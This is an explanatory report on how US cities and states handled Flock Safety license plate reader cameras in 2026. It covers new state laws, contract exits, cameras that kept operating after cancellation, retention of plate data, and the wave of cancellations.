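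Those safeguards did not persuade the council. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that Councilmember John Miki wanted police to have the right tools but heard residents say they did not trust the companies or others who might get the data. Aaron Tiedemann, a former council member, said the city should be wary "no matter the provider." Councilmember Robin López said another agency had falsely run his plate as stolen through Flock. He also asked which of his colleagues had relatives whose movements the government had tracked because of their immigration status.

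Albany's refusal removed the risk that any new data from city cameras would be misused, but the city gave up the help with burglaries and hit-and-runs that Galliano described. Denver kept that help and accepted a smaller risk of misuse.

Other large cities have followed Denver's example, usually over objections. Reno's council voted 5-2 in October for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes plate readers (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Fresno also chose Axon, despite an outcry from residents (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). In Los Angeles, nine of 15 council members voted to block an Axon pilot, but it went ahead because a veto needed ten votes (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

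Tempe, Arizona, considered going as far as Albany. Adams (2026), *Tempe councilmembers, police chief at odds over proposed ALPR ban*, reports that council members and the police chief disagreed in September over a proposal to ban plate readers altogether. It would have been the first such ban in the state.

### Three states passed new laws in 2026

A state law can bind every police department in the state, so a careful city depends less on its neighbors' policies. At least 23 states had regulated plate readers since 2007, according to Government Technology. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025) reports that legislators in at least 16 states introduced bills in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted them, and California's governor vetoed another. Oregon, Washington and Connecticut enacted laws in 2026, too late to affect the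 January decisions.

| | Oregon | Washington | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | March 31 | March 30 | October 1 |
| Usual retention limit | 30 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| Immigration enforcement | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Access for police in other states | For specific purposes, with a log | Only as a court case requires | Three neighboring states with a written pledge, others mostly with a warrant |
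| Main duty on suppliers | Monthly and quarterly audits, end-to-end encryption | Sharing off by default | No disclosure without the agency's consent, a warrant or a court order |

Oregon's Senate Bill 1516 bars police outside the state from having open-ended access, but an Oregon agency can still give them information for a specific law enforcement purpose. The agency must log who asked and how many cameras the search covered, according to *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026). Police must also publish suppliers' audits within two days, and anyone can sue to stop a violation, according to *SB 1516 A Staff Measure Summary* (Pascone, 2026).

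The Oregon Law Center, which later counted the immigration searches in Bend, supported regulation rather than a ban. In *Testimony Regarding the Dash 2 Amendment to SB 1516* (2026), it told senators that the proposed safeguards would let Oregonians have the safety benefits "without the significant harm." Willamette Week's *Flock congratulates Oregon for not restricting its operations too much* (2026) reported that Flock supported the final law too.

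The law's encryption rule could have been its strongest protection. A draft from the Oregon Legislature (2026) defined end-to-end encryption as a method that lets only the data's owner decrypt it or grant access. Under that definition, a company could not have handed over readable data in response to a subpoena, and investigators would have had to go to the police department. The definition would also have been hard to reconcile with a system like Flock's, in which the company's software reads the plates in the cloud.

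The final law requires end-to-end encryption but does not define it. The Source reports that a strict definition would shut out suppliers such as Axon when their current contracts expire. Bend faced this problem when its city manager considered adding fixed Axon cameras on Highway 97. State Senator Floyd Prozanski, whose committee worked on the bill, is open to defining the term later and says suppliers can decide whether they want to be in Oregon.

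Washington's law lets police search license plate data only in cases involving felonies, gross misdemeanors, stolen vehicles, wanted people, or missing or endangered people. Each search needs a specific purpose and a case number if there is one, and a deliberate search for a forbidden purpose is a crime. Supporters, including the ACLU of Washington, called the 21-day limit a compromise, according to *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act* by the American Immigration Council and IRIS.

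The law also addresses what happened in Bend and Mountain View. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) requires suppliers to turn off sharing with unauthorized agencies by default and bars them from changing the system "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the local agency. The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether notifying the agency is enough.

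Connecticut's law comes closest to covering the gaps that settings leave. It bars agencies from giving one another bulk or automatic access, so each request must concern a documented case. Police from Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island must promise in writing not to use the data for immigration enforcement. Other outside agencies, including federal ones, need a warrant unless they are checking a possible match in the terrorist screening database, according to *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026).

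New and renewed contracts in Connecticut must also bar the supplier from releasing data in response to a subpoena alone. This ban may not hold against a valid federal subpoena, since federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. CT Mirror (2026) reports that police representatives had told legislators a related bill could make crimes harder to solve.

All three laws depend on someone noticing violations. Illinois and California already had strict laws when outside agencies searched their cities' data, and it took audits, reporters and campaigners to uncover those searches. Ky Fireside, an organizer who served on Oregon's plate reader work group, told Nanguneri that the public, not internal police investigations, had found every misuse the group knew of. Fireside also doubted that ordinary residents could afford to sue a supplier.

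Public records are therefore part of the protection. EFF's *Open Records Laws Reveal ALPRs' Sprawling Surveillance* (2026) objects to state laws that block public access to plate reader data and, in some cases, to information derived from it. Releasing the raw data would expose drivers' movements, which is a good reason to keep it confidential. Connecticut keeps plate data confidential but makes audits and search logs public once the agency has removed the plate data from them.

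## What happened to the cameras, the contracts and the data afterwards?

Leaving Flock could take a few weeks or many months, depending on the contract, and several cities got no money back. Most plate records expire on their own, but Flock's standard terms let it keep using anonymized data indefinitely. In a few places, cameras stayed up or came back on after the city decided to stop using them. Many more local governments decided to leave Flock after the seven that did so in January.

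### Notice periods and refunds

Santa Cruz had to give Flock 30 days' notice. Manvel, Texas, also gave 30 days' notice in September 2026, and Midland, Texas, gave 60 days' notice in October, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). Some contracts renew automatically unless the city cancels them in time. Cohasset, Massachusetts, voted in August to end its contract before it renewed on September 29.

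Other contracts are much harder to leave. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board reviewed a master agreement that Flock had proposed to the city in March 2026. Berkeley could end it early only if Flock went out of business, or if Flock committed a serious violation (a "material breach") and failed to fix it within 30 days. Flock could leave if a scandal in Berkeley threatened the company's reputation. The board wanted the city to have the right to leave for any reason, with reasonable notice.

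The ACLU of Oregon warned that Flock's new contract terms make it harder to leave when a council refuses to approve or fund the service. Disputes would go to private arbitration under Georgia law. Local governments often leave by withholding money, as Lafayette, Colorado, and Caledonia, Wisconsin, did in October 2026 when they cut Flock from their 2027 budgets.

Bend could not get a refund. It had agreed in May 2025 to pay $19,900 for cameras and installation, The Source reports, and in July it paid another $4,100 to replace six standard cameras with four long-range ones. If the contract ran until May 1, 2026, the cameras were off for its last 113 days, and the unused share of the $24,000 was about $7,400. The Institute for Justice's figure of five months would make it $10,000. Both estimates are somewhat too high because part of the $24,000 was for installation.

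Switching the cameras off early cost Bend nothing extra, but the city gave up almost four months of use. A grant funded the original contract of nearly $20,000, according to KTVZ. Santa Cruz gave up about ten weeks of use, counting from its vote to the original expiry date, worth roughly $4,800 at the contract price.

A council can avoid losing prepaid money by deciding to cancel before the next payment is due, so the timing of its decision can matter more than the notice period. The council in Bandera, Texas, voted 3-2 to cancel on May 12, 2026, and then learned that the city had paid Flock's $17,000 invoice in March, according to the Bandera Bulletin's *Council terminates Flock contract in 3-2 vote* (2026). Columbia Heights, Minnesota, also lost money it had prepaid.

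### Some cameras stayed up or came back on

Flock owns the cameras, so a city that takes them down itself risks a dispute with the company. Verona, Wisconsin, faced this problem after its council voted in November 2025 not to renew a contract for three cameras. 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* describes emails in which city staff repeatedly asked Flock to collect the cameras. Flock told the staff not to remove them. A Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable the cameras remotely, and a Flock work order scheduled them for maintenance instead of removal.

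Verona covered the cameras with black plastic bags. Its mayor, Luke Diaz, said he was "100% certain that they were still working" after the contract ended. A Flock spokesperson blamed the confusion on Verona's decision not to renew its contract instead of cancelling it midway. That may explain why Flock's staff had no removal order at first, but the city had made clear in its emails what it wanted.

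Sunset Valley also let its contract run out. On May 16, 2026, Kestner, the resident who had campaigned against the cameras, wrote that Flock had left them running three months after the contract expired. He said that the city had taped over two lenses and that the other cameras had scanned a million plates since the city told Flock to stop.

His post includes no confirmation from the city or Flock, and he does not explain how he arrived at a million. Someone looking at a camera from the street usually can't tell whether it is sending pictures. But the events in Verona make his account more believable, and if city staff did tape over two lenses, they probably thought those cameras might still be recording. Kestner presumed that Flock wanted the data for its other customers. The Verona emails suggest instead that Flock handled removals badly when a contract lapsed.

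Cambridge removed its 16 cameras in late October 2025, but Flock technicians installed two more in late November. They were following an old work order that should have been cancelled when the city closed its account, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). Flock itself told the city about the installation, which supports the explanation that it was a mistake. Cambridge still called it a material breach and ended the contract, and the two cameras were also removed.

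Eugene's reactivated camera was more troubling because police heard about it from a community member rather than from Flock. Hansen-White reports that Eugene then ended its contract, as did Springfield and Lane County.

These four cases show that a camera may keep running after a council vote, an expired contract or an order to Flock. They are a small share of all the cancellations, and none of them shows that Flock deliberately kept cameras running to collect data. A bag over the lens blocks the camera's view even if the software is still running, and it does not require the city to remove Flock's property. Many cities have used bags since, including Lincoln Park, Michigan, which covered its cameras in the fall of 2026 while its council was still deciding what to do.

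### What happens to the plate records

The system automatically deletes most records at the end of the retention period. Fortune (2026) reported that Tempe, Arizona, shut down its cameras in August 2026 and that its remaining data was due to be deleted automatically unless it was tied to an open case. Santa Cruz had a 30-day limit, so even if its cameras recorded until the contract ended on February 12, the last ordinary records should have been deleted by mid-March. Records that police had saved for a case could last longer.

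That assumes Flock keeps to the schedule after the customer leaves. The agreement proposed to Berkeley did not expressly require Flock to delete the city's data when the contract ended. The oversight board wanted to add that requirement, along with written proof of deletion. In South Windsor, Connecticut, the council voted in October both to remove the cameras and to purge their data.

A city can lose access to its data without the data being deleted. After the Los Angeles police department's contract lapsed in July 2026, officers could no longer see the data, but it was still in Flock's cloud and would become available again under a new contract, according to Fortune (2026). This is convenient for a department that expects to return, but a city that wants its records deleted has reason to ask for written confirmation that they were.

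The Berkeley agreement would let Flock keep using anonymized data to develop its products even after the contract ended. Fortune (2026) describes a similar default clause that grants a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" license. Boston's police and the ACLU of Massachusetts wanted that clause changed.

How much this threatens privacy depends on what Flock removes. Berkeley's board argued that plate scans are easy to link back to people when they include times and places. If the data still shows one car's trips, someone who knows where its driver lives and works could probably identify the car without a plate number. An hourly count of cars passing a corner would not have this problem. The agreement refers only to "commercially available standards" for removing identifying details, so a city cannot tell from the contract which kind of data Flock will keep.

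The Berkeley agreement would also transfer to any company that bought Flock, without the city's consent, so the city's data could end up with a company it had not chosen.

### Bend considered new cameras within months

Bend's city manager, Eric King, proposed new fixed plate readers at the city's entry and exit points on May 1, 2026. The old contract was due to expire that month. The new readers would come from Axon, which already supplied the ones in the city's patrol cars. Axon and the police would first evaluate two demonstration units. The Source reports that a $19,000 state grant with an emphasis on organized retail theft would cover part of the cost, but the city had not said how much it would add or how many cameras it wanted.

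King could have approved the purchase without a council vote. Jonathan Westmoreland, a local privacy advocate, objected that a small grant would become "the foot in the door" for a much larger system. On May 18, Police Chief Mike Krantz said that "no decisions have been made," according to The Source. Two days later, Mayor Melanie Kebler promised that the council would vote and that residents could comment first.

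Privacy advocates then said Axon's system did not meet Oregon's new encryption rule. Bend could keep using the readers in its patrol cars until the Axon contract expires in July 2027, but any new cameras had to comply immediately. The Source called this a "roadblock" on June 29 and reported no approval for the new cameras.

In June, interim sheriff Ty Rupert of surrounding Deschutes County left plate readers out of a planned $2.4 million Axon contract for Tasers, body cameras and dashboard cameras. He said he had listened to public concern since news broke that immigration-related searches had included Bend's cameras.

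### Santa Cruz, Watertown and Natick had left the door open

Santa Cruz's eight cameras were out of use by early March. The council had told staff to look for a supplier with stronger safeguards, but the city probably had not signed with one by October 22. On that date, the city was still listed in the Institute for Justice's database, which leaves out governments that switched suppliers. This is weak evidence, because the institute may not revisit old entries. In neighboring Monterey County, supervisors rejected a new Flock contract in September and ordered the sheriff to remove the cameras.

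Watertown and Natick were also still in the database in October. Watertown had planned to finish a police policy before considering another supplier, and Natick had set up a working group. Both could therefore return to plate readers without reversing their January decisions.

Two communities near Natick decided to stop using Flock cameras while Natick was still considering them. Framingham voted in June not to renew its contract. In August, Wellesley, whose police chief had praised the readers, ended a two-year Flock trial about a year early, saying the landscape had "overwhelmingly" changed. A new Flock system in Natick would therefore be less useful than in January, because the town's police would have fewer nearby cameras to search.

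### Other cameras still record the same drivers

After a city drops its cameras, other cameras can still record its residents' license plates when they drive elsewhere. Sunset Valley is surrounded by Austin. Austin police no longer have direct access to Flock's database, but malls, homeowners' associations and stores such as Home Depot there still have Flock cameras, according to KUT (2026). The Texas Department of Public Safety also runs cameras on state-owned roads in Austin and shares the data directly with more than 200 Texas agencies.

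Drivers going south from Bend on Highway 97 can pass Sunriver's four Flock cameras. Asheville, North Carolina, ended its contract in August, but other governments still had cameras inside the city limits. In New York, the city of Newburgh cancelled, while the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras.

Dropping local cameras still reduces what the system collects, especially about people who rarely leave town. It also changes who sets the rules for searches. Sunset Valley's council could decide who searched the data from its own cameras, but it has no say over a mall's cameras or the state's.

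### Cancellations surged in August

The Institute for Justice's database had 284 entries by October 22, 2026. More than 200 are dated August or later, including at least 85 in August and 89 in September. January's seven decisions make up about 2.5% of the total.

Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, found the same jump in a separate count. It counted 90 cities and counties that ended Flock contracts in August, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The two groups' August totals are close, though their counting rules may differ. Both groups oppose the way police use the cameras.

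San Diego joined them on November 16, after the database's cutoff. Support for the cameras had begun to weaken in October, when a council committee voted unanimously to advance the cancellation (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). Councilmember Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support that month. Two more members, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, followed after learning that police had used the cameras to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. All three had backed the technology in 2025, and their reversal gave opponents enough votes to override a veto.

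According to the later details in NBC 7 San Diego's report, the department's internal affairs unit was investigating an officer who allegedly had an inappropriate relationship with the victim, and it used the cameras to track both of them. The report's opening suggests instead that an officer misused the cameras to track the victim. The department said its policy allowed the internal affairs tracking and that it had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations. If the policy did allow it, an audit that only checked whether searches followed policy would have approved the searches the council objected to.

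### The stated reasons became broader

Federal access was still a common reason for dropping the cameras in the first half of 2026. Lynnwood and Edmonds in Washington and South Tucson in Arizona all cited it, and Woodburn, Oregon, ended its contract in June after an audit found that ICE had gained access. Other reasons are much more common in the database's entries from August onward.

| Reason | Place | What happened |
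|---|---|---|
| Officer misuse | Chesterton, Indiana | The council ended the program after the town appointed a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal |
| Officer misuse | Chandler, Arizona | The city left after an audit found misuse |
| Fourth Amendment | Neenah, Wisconsin | The council unanimously cut the funding |
| State funding in Texas | Plano | The city disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop paying for the technology |
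| State permits in Florida | Leon, Wakulla, Franklin and Liberty counties | The counties left after the state revoked permits for cameras on state roads |
| Cost | Itasca County, Minnesota | The county called the contract "easy money to cut" |
| Smaller network | Richmond, Virginia | The mayor said the tool was "less useful" now that other governments had left |

Fear of immigration enforcement may not have faded. Newburgh's council acted in September after residents and council members raised concerns about federal agents gathering data, and many other entries mention only "privacy" or "backlash," which could include the same fear. But opposition had clearly spread beyond places that wanted to protect immigrants. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, criticized the technology after two officers were arrested for alleged misuse, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation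 into how Flock handles data.

The Texas and Florida cases are weaker evidence of local opposition than a council vote prompted by residents, because some of these places might have kept their cameras if their states had not intervened. Hewitt, Texas, cited the loss of state money, and Panama City, Florida, acted after the state ruled that its cameras had to leave the public right of way.

Richmond's reason could make further cancellations more likely, because each departure leaves the remaining departments with fewer cameras to search. That loss matters less to a city that mainly wants alerts from its own streets.

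### Flock said it was still growing

Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in August that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one. The company would not say how many new customers that meant. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations by late August. If Flock's ratio applied to all of them, the company would have gained about 1,650 city customers in eight months, equal to about a third of the 5,000 communities it said used its products.

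That would be remarkable growth for a company that later cut jobs because it grew more slowly than expected. The ratio is more plausible if "nonrenewals" excluded contracts that cities ended early, which make up most of the entries in the Institute for Justice's database. If Flock counts trials as partnerships, the ratio also gives a free trial in a small town the same weight as the loss of a large city.

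Some places were still interested in Flock cameras. In August, Junction City, Oregon, near Eugene, considered a Flock contract for about $29,500, with the first 90 days free. Several council members supported plate readers, but the council postponed the decision until its spring budget because it had not set aside any money.

Flock had roughly 1,600 employees before a round of voluntary departures in October, according to Primack, and the layoffs announced on December 2 left it with about 1,000. The company did not directly blame cancelled contracts or officer misuse for the layoffs, ABC News reports. It promised a new product to prevent misuse of its plate readers but did not explain how the product would work.

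Flock's leaders told staff they would discuss how to "accelerate growth in 2027," according to an internal email published in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (Cox, 2026). Drones, which the company called its fastest-growing product line, will become a separate brand with their own engineering team.
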